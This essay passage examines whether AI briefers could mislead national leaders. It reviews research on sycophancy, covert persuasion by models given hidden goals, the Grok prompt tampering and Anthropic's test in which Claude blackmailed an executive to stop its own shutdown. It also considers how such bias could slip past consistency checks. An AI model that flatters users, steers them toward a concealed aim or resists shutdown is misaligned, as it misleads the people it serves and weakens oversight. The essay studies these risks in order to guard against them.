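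Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. That agreement is less striking because 47 of them had written papers in the review. The researchers disagreed widely about how sycophantic particular behaviours were, especially those that involved only a deferential or reassuring tone. On average, though, they rated presenting selective evidence for a user's opinion about as sycophantic as openly agreeing with it.

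Tests of sycophancy can contradict each other. SycEval, which checks whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered. ELEPHANT, which covers advice on personal matters, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. An agency that buys a model because it scored well on one of these tests may still know little about how it will behave on the other kind of task.

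### How training rewards agreement

Most of the surveyed researchers blamed training on people's ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how this could happen. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this training.)

When a user has a fact wrong, a rater may prefer an answer that agrees with him over one that corrects him, because agreeing seems kinder or because the rater shares the mistake. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2024 that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for how truthful the answers are. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, so it learns to score agreement higher, and the language model trained on its scores learns to agree more.

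A mild preference for agreement among raters can make a model agree with users' mistakes much more often. Suppose a model initially agrees with a particular mistake 20% of the time, and raters choose any answer that agrees over any answer that corrects the mistake 60% of the time. The standard formula for turning such choices into scores gives the agreeing answer a score that is higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β, where β measures how hard the developers push the model towards high scores. If β is 1, the trained model agrees 27% of the time. If β is 5, it agrees 65% of the time, which is more often than the raters chose agreement.

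If the model almost never agrees with a mistake before this training, the training has little agreement to amplify. The danger is greater when the model is uncertain and could plausibly answer either way, as it often could on an intelligence question with thin evidence.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them with publicly available reward models, which predict ratings. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, its answers became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

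The reward models therefore favoured correction on most of the questions. Even so, the language model was more sycophantic after full training on such scores than before it. These were also quiz questions, whose answers a rater can look up. A rater judging a forecast of a foreign leader's next move has no answer to check, and may have little to judge it by except whether it sounds right.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer. An intelligence agency would create this arrangement if it adjusted a model using officials' ratings of the briefings they had requested.

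### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

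OpenAI had missed the problem in its review before the release. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision. Their approval was poor evidence, because people can be expected to like a model that flatters them.

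### How a model differs from a yes-man

A model trained this way resembles the subordinate in Prendergast's theory, who does best when his report matches his chief's opinion. Both need some clue to what that opinion is. But the subordinate is thinking of his career, while a language model has no job or promotion at stake, and its developers have usually finished training it before the official types his question. An agency might make its analysts more candid by protecting them from dismissal, but that would not make a model more candid.

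A user can check whether a model is telling him what he wants to hear by starting a new conversation, stating the opposite opinion and seeing whether the answer changes, provided the system has no memory of the first conversation. This would be difficult with an analyst, who would remember what his chief had told him. Colonel Hawkins admitted only to a colleague he trusted that he thought there were 500,000 enemy troops in Vietnam.

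Every copy of a model also has the same habits, whereas Stalin had both Golikov, who told him to discount the warnings, and Fitin, who didn't. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the default personality was the same for all of them. Two officials with opposite opinions could each find support from the same model, so the copies would not all reach the same conclusion. But if a whole government shares an assumption, as Israel's did in 1973, a sycophantic model might endorse it in every office, with no copy more likely than the others to challenge it.

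### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The Decoder gives the example of someone who asked whether it was wrong to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

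An earlier version of the study, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, describes the comparison in more detail. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer he was not at fault in 51% of cases. The human figure was zero, but only because the researchers had picked posts with that verdict. Their other human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. Both commenters and columnists may be blunter than most people would be with a friend.

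The final study also included three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, which appears in the earlier version, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic one came away more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

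They nevertheless rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality, and they trusted it more. A leader who chose briefing software by how useful it felt might therefore choose a product that flattered him. The experiment measured only what people said right after a conversation, so it doesn't show whether they later behaved differently, or how an official with experienced advisers would react.

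### Asking and telling

The wording of a request also matters. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about health, relationships and hobbies. One was whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, some plain and others beginning with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced", and gave them all to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI graders scored the answers for agreement, flattery and similar faults.

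The models' answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than their answers to the matching questions. Scores also rose with the user's certainty, mostly between a plain statement and "I believe", while "I am convinced" added only a little more. The models were somewhat more sycophantic when the belief was the speaker's own than when the prompt attributed it to "the user".

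Part of the gap between questions and statements may be built into the test, because a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. This makes it harder to explain why sycophancy increased as the statements became more certain. But the typical answer scored only 1 out of 15, so most of the sycophancy was mild. Two of the three models were also the graders. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment could not show a model abandoning something true.

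The finding resembles the advice implied by Prendergast's model, that a boss should hide his opinion until the report is in. An official who asks "Is Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme?" should get a less sycophantic answer than one who writes "I'm convinced that Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme." Dubois and colleagues found that telling an AI model to turn statements into questions before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

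### Are newer models less sycophantic?

AI systems probably do tell users what they want to hear by openly agreeing with them. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models they tested and GPT-5, a later model from the same company, the least. Ye and colleagues also cite figures that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in April 2026. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It reported that new training had roughly halved the rate for relationship conversations in two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

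The rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back, twice the rate in the others. Some of that difference may come from the subjects discussed, since people are more likely to argue about things they feel strongly about. But officials argue with their briefers too, so a model that does well on a single question may do worse in a long exchange with an official.

These results don't settle whether sycophancy as a whole is falling. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and Ye and colleagues think independent researchers still need to confirm the companies' claims. OpenAI said it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, but the model still did badly on ELEPHANT's open-ended questions about personal matters. Ye and colleagues also found that neither company's published rules for its models clearly address selective framing or omission. A model trained only to stand firm when users contradict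 it may score better while still choosing the evidence they like.

### Probability estimates and summaries

Most studies of sycophancy concern personal advice or questions with known answers, and few concern officials or intelligence assessments. The closest evidence is on how much a stated opinion changes a model's answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "I believe the answer is X" to questions. When X was wrong, models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates for each family ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

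Forecasts are harder to judge because nobody knows the right answer yet. Katherine Atwell and colleagues therefore compared models with Bayes' rule, and found that the models moved further towards the user's belief than the rule allows. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises a fair question, because a user's opinion can itself be evidence. For example, an ambassador who expects a coup may have good reasons that he hasn't given the model.

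Suppose the chance of an attack, based on the reports alone, is 40%. The official asking the model expects an attack, and his hunches are right 60% of the time, whether or not an attack is coming. By Bayes' rule, his opinion should raise the estimate to 50%. If the model's estimate is 70%, the extra 20 points are sycophancy.

In a briefing, however, even 50% could mislead him, because he wants to know what the reports add to his own hunch. If he takes the 50% as coming from the reports alone and then adjusts for his opinion, he will arrive at 60%, having counted that opinion twice. He would be better off with a model that ignored his opinion and told him 40%.

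Researchers have begun to test AI systems on tasks closer to an intelligence analyst's. Ye and colleagues list a 2026 study of whether AI coding tools manipulate statistical analyses, and *Pander Score* (2026) cites another on sycophancy in financial applications. In both settings, the AI weighs evidence for someone who may want a particular result, though neither involves secret sources or a president's policy.

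In the CIA's planned system of AI "co-workers", the user will normally be an analyst, so a sycophantic model would support the analyst's theory before any leader saw the draft. The CIA officers who had decided that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges might have received a well-written argument from such a model that they were right. The leader's wishes could still affect the draft. An analyst may tell the model whom it is for, and a president's opinions are often in the news stories and speeches on which developers train models, so a neutrally worded question might not hide what he wants to hear.

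Researchers could test this by giving a model the same twelve reports several times, changing only the description of the reader's opinion, and asking each time for a one-page summary and a probability. They could then compare the probabilities and note which reports each summary left out.

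## Could an AI briefer with aims of its own mislead a leader?

An AI briefer with an aim of its own would slant its answers towards an outcome, such as a war, a treaty or a bigger budget for one agency, whoever was reading, whereas a sycophantic model slants its answers towards the reader's opinion. "Aim" here means only that the system's output keeps pushing in one direction, not that the system wants anything. In experiments, models with hidden instructions have changed people's opinions and choices, and many of those people did not notice. There is much less evidence that models acquire such aims in training.

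### Why flattery is easier to notice

Most people know to be wary of advice they want to hear. This helps protect them against a flatterer, but not against an AI briefer whose slant may be unwelcome. A leader who hopes for peace and keeps reading that a neighbouring country is arming may even take the bad news as a sign of honesty.

A reader can expose a sycophantic model by stating the opposite opinion and seeing whether the answer changes. This check also fails on a goal-directed model, because its slant doesn't depend on what the reader has revealed. If two officials disagreed about whether an attack was coming, the model would give them both the same answer, and they would probably treat the agreement as confirmation. Phrasing the question neutrally wouldn't help either, for the same reason.

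Human informants can also have aims of their own, as Curveball did when he sought asylum, but he was a single source whom others could have checked. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, finds a closer parallel in Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union while running the MI6 section that worked against Soviet intelligence. Besides stealing secrets, Philby helped his service decide what its information about the Soviets meant, and he knew which of its suspicions were growing.

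### How true sentences can serve an aim

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested how giving a model an objective changes its account of the same facts. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, each with three facts in favour and three against, and had models summarise the facts for that person. They ran every scenario twice. The second time, they told the model it worked for an institution that wanted a particular result, such as higher enrolment, but did not ask it to mislead anyone.

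The objective hardly ever made the 12 model configurations leave out a fact, but it did change the order of the facts. Across all pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first more often than before, by 4 to 17 percentage points depending on the model. The wording also shifted in the institution's favour in all 12 configurations. For example, a summary can describe a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

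Six facts fit easily into a short summary, so the models had little need to omit any. A briefer with thousands of reports has to omit most of them, and *JANUS* can't show how an objective would affect what the briefer leaves out.

Even a small omission can matter. Suppose the twelve reports in the earlier example had split evenly on whether an attack was coming. The leader began at 50% and should stay there. If the briefer leaves out two of the reports against an attack, the leader ends at 80%, although he has seen ten of the twelve reports and all ten are accurate.

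An inspector who checked the briefing for three of the original twelve reports, chosen at random, would have about a 45% chance of finding at least one missing. That would prove little, because every summary leaves things out. To show bias, the inspector would have to compare many briefings and find that the missing reports usually supported the same conclusion.

### What such a briefer would need

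An AI system could mislead a leader this way only if it controlled what he saw, kept the same aim from one briefing to the next, and was his only source.

AI systems already have some control over what intelligence reaches leaders, since agencies use them to sort intercepts and summarise documents. A program that sorts messages can hide the most material, but it may have no information about who will use the messages or why. A program that briefs the leader can have his questions and his calendar, but analysts have usually read much of the material before the program receives it. An agency that let one system do both jobs would lose the protection that comes from separating them.

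A steady aim matters because random errors tend to cancel out over many briefings, while a constant slant builds up. Software can easily maintain such a slant, because an instruction or a habit from training can affect every conversation. But developers often replace their models, and a habit that arose by accident in one may be absent from the next.

Leaders usually have other sources, except in the kind of crisis Johnson faced in 1964 and the Israeli cabinet faced in 1973. But a leader may have fewer sources than he thinks. If three departments use the same model to summarise the same reports, he learns little more from their agreement than from one summary.

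### Where an aim could come from

Training can produce an aim that nobody chose. Suppose a developer trained a model by scoring how often officials acted on its briefings. Alarming briefings would probably score well, so the model would learn to write more of them, even if everyone involved only wanted it to be useful.

A person can also deliberately give an AI briefer an aim. The company that owns the model could do this, as could the agency or contractor that writes its instructions, or an intruder who gets access to those instructions. Two episodes in 2025 involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

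For several hours on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) cites its reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed Grok's prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every question, without permission. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), whoever made it bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes.

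Musk had himself accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people" (SpaceDaily), but this is not evidence of who changed the prompt. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025). The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

People noticed the change within hours because Grok raised the subject in answers about baseball. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

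In July xAI released Grok 4, which sometimes searched for Musk's opinion on an issue before giving its own, as The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported. In *Grok*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer, though he admitted this was a "gotcha" question.

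According to xAI's explanation, quoted in a later post by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but because xAI had made it, it looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". xAI then adjusted the prompt.

If that explanation is right, the model slanted its answers toward its owner's opinions, rather than the reader's, without anyone ordering it to. Willison could see the model's search terms, which gave him a clue to the slant. A model that had picked up its owner's opinions in training wouldn't need to search for them, so users wouldn't have that clue.

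### What biased advice does to people's choices

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment with biased models that most closely resembles an official's work. The researchers asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each person proposed a budget, discussed it with a model and then revised it. The researchers had given the model liberal, conservative or neutral instructions without telling the participants.

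Participants from both parties moved towards the model's bias. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but emphasised different aspects of the budget, such as citizens' safety or fairness.

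About 54% of the people who used a biased model recognised that it was biased, but the bias seemed to influence them as much as it influenced those who didn't notice. The sample was too small to rule out a small benefit from noticing. The study also used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

Later experiments suggest that an AI with a hidden goal can steer people toward harmful choices even without being given manipulation tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical financial or emotional problems with a model. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the model had a hidden objective, compared with 12.8% when it was neutral. The rate was about the same (41.5%) when the model also had a list of psychological tactics. The financial results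 follow the same pattern, but the paper gives two different figures for the neutral model, 35.8% and 28.3%.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told one version to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive anyone or invent anything. On policy questions, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained manipulation, such as appeals to fear, compared with 8.8% of the second's. But the two versions changed opinions about equally, and both changed them more than a set of one-sided information cards did.

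On health supplements, however, the version told not to deceive did worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held. Still, the policy result means that a rule against deception in a model's instructions may not protect readers if the instructions also contain a hidden goal.

Screening an AI briefer's text for manipulation may not protect a leader. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked models for everyday advice, with hidden incentives behind many of the answers. The manipulative techniques that automated detectors found did not correlate with how far people changed their minds.

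*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what happens when a model also conceals its purpose. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The last column shows what share of the books a person named as promoted really were promoted, on average, with people who noticed nothing counted as zero.

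| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

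The secretive chatbot sold far fewer sponsored books than the open one, but it still sold about twice as many as chance would predict, and fewer than one in six of its users noticed any bias. A briefer that tried to hide its bias might likewise have a smaller effect on each decision.

A written summary can shift opinions without any conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, found that readers of mock search pages moved towards the position of the AI summary. Their attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

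Specific warnings may work better than a reader's own suspicions. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) finds that a model persuades people less if they think it is politically biased. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that disclosing the intent to persuade has a similar effect. But someone has to know about the AI's aim before they can warn the reader.

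All these experiments used members of the public, mostly on questions they had not studied. An official with years of experience and a staff to consult might be harder to persuade, though he might be easier to persuade about an unfamiliar country, where he has little to compare the briefing with.

### Winning an argument and leaving something out

AI models can now beat skilled people at open persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3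 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

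A morning briefing leaves a model little room to persuade by piling up claims, because the leader has only a few minutes and perhaps a page to read. People who already knew more about an issue were also somewhat less susceptible to AI's extra persuasiveness. The experiment may therefore overstate how well AI would persuade an informed leader.

It also doesn't test omission, which is a briefer's main source of power. A listener in a debate knows that someone is trying to change his mind, and he can object to a weak argument or ask an opponent to answer it. But a leader can't object when a briefer leaves out a report he has never heard of.

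The effects on opinion mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would matter less for a leader who had already ordered an attack because of the briefing, and another briefing the next morning could renew the effect.

### Do present models have aims of their own?

At present, the more credible danger is that a person will write an aim into a model's instructions. The biased models in almost all the experiments were given their aims this way, so the results show what a model can do with an aim but not whether it would develop one itself.

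The best-known evidence that a model might act against its owners comes from artificial tests. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. Graves, who recounts the tests, adds that in May 2026 Anthropic reported a blackmail rate "near zero" for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

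Anthropic's most recent explanation is that the model was imitating fiction, since its training text includes decades of stories about machines that resist being turned off. If so, the blackmail was a response to one dramatic scene rather than a steady aim that would show up in routine summaries. But those stories could also slant intelligence work. Graves asks whether a model trained on so many stories of doom might treat them as evidence that disaster is coming.

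She also cites cases where a model's answers hid what was happening inside it, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

The evidence on ordinary news summaries is more reassuring. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) audited 41,331 summaries of articles from 15 outlets across the political spectrum. The articles supported about 83% of the sentences in the summaries, and the summaries were less partisan than the articles. This is evidence against a strong political aim in those products, but the audit would not reveal a narrower aim, such as favouring a particular company or war.

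The summaries also expressed less fear and anger than the originals. News readers may welcome that, but someone reporting from a border post may have good reason to be afraid. A model that toned down the fear in every such report would consistently make the danger seem milder to a leader, even though nobody had given it that aim.

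## Which safeguards work for human analysts, and would they work for AI?

The United States wrote most of its current rules for honest intelligence analysis after the intelligence failure on Iraq. Analysts have to cite their sources and state their doubts, and they have someone to complain to if a superior pressures them. When the Trump administration pressured the agencies in 2025, some unwelcome judgments survived, but people who had written them lost their jobs. Some of these safeguards would do nothing for an AI briefer, but officials can test an AI in ways they could never test a human analyst.

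### The rules after Iraq

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004. One section, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for keeping finished assessments timely, objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources. That person reviews assessments but may not help write them. Another section gives analysts an ombudsman, who can advise them, arbitrate and open inquiries into politicization. The act also calls on the director to ensure that agencies consider alternative explanations, as Zulauf notes.

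The director's office (ODNI) first issued detailed rules in 2007, as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, weigh other explanations and say how a judgment differs from earlier ones. They must also use fixed terms for probability, such as "likely" for 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%. They may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because "high confidence" describes the basis for a judgment and readers could mistake it for the chance of an event.

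These rules would have exposed some of the faults in the Iraq estimate. Its drafters would have had to say that nobody had checked Curveball's reliability and explain why their figure for the chemical stockpile had grown. But an assessment can meet every standard and still be wrong. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* points out that the directive rests on three assumptions: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

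The directive also says analysts should bring significant disagreements, such as those between two agencies, to readers' attention. The main message has to come first, but the directive doesn't say where disagreements go, so they could still end up in an annex, as the State Department's doubts about African uranium did in 2002. It is less clear what an analyst can expect if he disagrees with his own agency, as Sam Adams did in 1967 after the CIA settled with the military on the number of enemy troops.

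ODNI's ombudsman reports to one of the director's deputies, and analysts in other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first. The law has required the CIA to have an ombudsman since 2020, but according to the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*, the CIA's director appoints him. Many analysts don't know about their ombudsman. In ODNI's survey for 2021–22, 63% of respondents knew what their agency's ombudsman did, and 88% of those knew how to contact him, so only a little over half of all respondents knew both.

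### What held in 2025

The National Intelligence Council kept its main judgment on Venezuela despite a written request to revise it, and in early 2026 it still produced an assessment that undercut hopes of toppling Iran's government. We can't tell how much the standards contributed, but they probably helped, because analysts would have to explain in writing why they had reversed a judgment. An official could still soften a sentence quietly.

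The safeguards helped the people involved much less. The ombudsman can open an inquiry, but the directive gives him no power to reinstate anyone. Curlee calls the arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator" because the ombudsman works inside the office that may be applying the pressure.

Officials also invoked objectivity to justify withdrawing reports. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* adds some detail on the 19 reports that the CIA retracted or revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members come from outside the agencies, picked them from the hundreds it had reviewed. The CIA published redacted versions of three, and several former officials who read them questioned its reasons. The other 16 may have had real faults, but outsiders can't check them.

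The best evidence of how analysts felt comes from the CIA ombudsman's yearly survey. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July article in The Atlantic, which reported that the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Trump's return. The results are secret, and nobody has said how many people answered. Because the survey was voluntary, employees with a grievance may be overrepresented. According to Al Jazeera's summary of the same article, most respondents were satisfied with their immediate managers, which suggests the pressure came mainly from the top. As a safeguard, the survey was useful for recording the problem but had no means of stopping it.

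Dissent may also have suffered, because agencies can only record a disagreement in a document they share. *US Intelligence Sharing Slows Amid CIA-ODNI Turf War Under Gabbard*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, relays officials' claims that the CIA stopped writing joint assessments with the council in 2025. An ODNI official replied that the number of assessments was close to the historical trend, but that doesn't show whether they included the CIA's views.

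### The reforms proposed in 2026

A Senate bill would put Directive 203 into law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). This would prevent a director from rewriting the standards alone. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version of the yearly intelligence bill on 20 July, so the two chambers would still have to agree on a text.

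Curlee supports putting the standards into law but doesn't think that is enough, because the standards bind analysts but not the leaders who bury their work. She wants any withdrawal or major revision of an assessment to be explained in writing and reported to the congressional intelligence committees, with the dissents preserved. She would have the ombudsman report directly to those committees and give him the legal protections of an inspector general, including written notice before anyone could remove him. She would also require that Congress be notified when a director dismisses the council's chair.

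These changes would make pressure more visible, which helps if the official applying it fears exposure. They would do less against an administration that defends its dismissals in public, as Gabbard's office did. Curlee herself doubts that any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law.

A contributor to Just Security proposes keeping a record of what intelligence agencies believed before a war. Presidents must already notify Congress when they send forces into hostilities, but no rule ensures that Congress also receives the assessments made beforehand, with their confidence levels, gaps and dissents. Congressional committees could use the record to compare later claims of success with what analysts had expected. The contributor also wants a standing review board independent of ODNI, and mandatory reports to Congress on significant revisions.

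The record would not stop a determined president, and it would include any mistakes in the assessments. In August 1964 it would have included the NSA's faulty translation. But it could have saved time after the Iraq invasion, when the Senate committee did not finish comparing officials' statements with the intelligence behind them until 2008.

### What an AI briefer can and can't take over

Rules about writing apply fairly well to AI. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) describes what a text-generating tool would have to do to meet two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards, on separating evidence from judgment and on considering alternatives. It would have to cite the original documents, mark what it took from them word for word and avoid adding its own labels. If a surveillance team saw a suspect run red lights and drive the wrong way up a one-way street,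 the summary should give those facts before suggesting that he was trying to lose pursuers. The tool would also have to show why the evidence for each alternative explanation was weaker.

An analyst can check a briefing's citations by opening the documents, but this only helps him check the reports that the briefing includes. To find out what is missing, he needs a log of every report the system received and whether it used each one. The software around the model should keep this log because, as The Cipher Brief warns, a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached a conclusion.

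AI models can also be required to state their confidence, but a model can write "likely" without being right 55% to 80% of the time, the range the word is meant to convey. Agencies could test this by saving the model's original forecasts and scoring them once the outcomes are known. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A model can make thousands of forecasts for such a test, but few of them will concern events as rare as a surprise attack.

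Human dissent is harder to replace with AI. The dissent from the Energy Department's centrifuge experts gave readers reason to doubt the main judgment because the experts had studied the tubes and disagreed with it. A model will write an opposing view on request, but a view it would have written whatever the evidence showed gives readers much less reason for doubt.

Job protection and conscience don't carry over to AI at all. Zulauf (2021), the agencies' ombudsman from 2018 to 2021, wrote that objectivity depends on formal processes and sometimes on personal courage. Adams, for example, complained to the CIA's inspector general and later went to the press. A model that slants its summaries because of its training has no conflicting assessment to report, so it won't complain. The ombudsman would depend on an analyst who had read enough of the original reports to notice the slant, and the agency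 would still have to protect that analyst's job.

McMahon would add a rule to Directive 203 that analysts who use AI tools must rely on their own judgment and be able to explain it. But he admits that an analyst may not know that AI has already sorted or summarised the material he is reading. The Senate bill would order a review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence, and it would require them to tell Congress about novel uses of AI before deploying them.

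McMahon sets out criteria for testing whether models meet the standards but gives no results. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by an American air force intelligence unit, asks how anyone could verify that a model is objective and faithful to its sources. The unit notes that the same input can produce different outputs and that models sometimes invent sources. These problems also complicate the CIA's plan to have AI compare drafts with the standards. A model checking its own draft may also miss the mistakes it habitually makes.

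### Running the same briefing twice

The following hypothetical test uses the same twelve reports as before, four with evidence for an attack and eight with evidence against. Together, they imply about a 6% chance of an attack.

An official asks an AI system to choose six of the twelve reports for a short briefing. In one run he tells it that the leader expects an attack, and in the other that the leader doesn't. The system has no memory between runs. The table shows which reports three imaginary systems choose, and the probability a leader would assign to an attack if he assumed those six were all the evidence.

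| System | Leader expects an attack | Leader expects no attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 2 for, 4 against (20%) | 2 for, 4 against (20%) | None |
| Sycophantic | 4 for, 2 against (80%) | 1 for, 5 against (6%) | 74 points |
| Fixed slant towards attack | 4 for, 2 against (80%) | 4 for, 2 against (80%) | None |

The test catches the sycophantic system but misses the fixed slant completely, because that system's score for consistency is as good as the even-handed one's. (Even the even-handed briefing leaves the leader at 20%, because six reports are weaker evidence than twelve. He would do better if it also told him the totals.)

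One pair of runs isn't enough, because a model's choices vary by chance. About a third of the time, a system that picked six reports at random would include at least one more report of an attack in the first run than in the second. It would include at least three more, as the sycophantic system does, in fewer than 2% of pairs. With twenty runs for each opinion, chance would rarely move the average by more than about half a report, so the official could detect a much milder bias.

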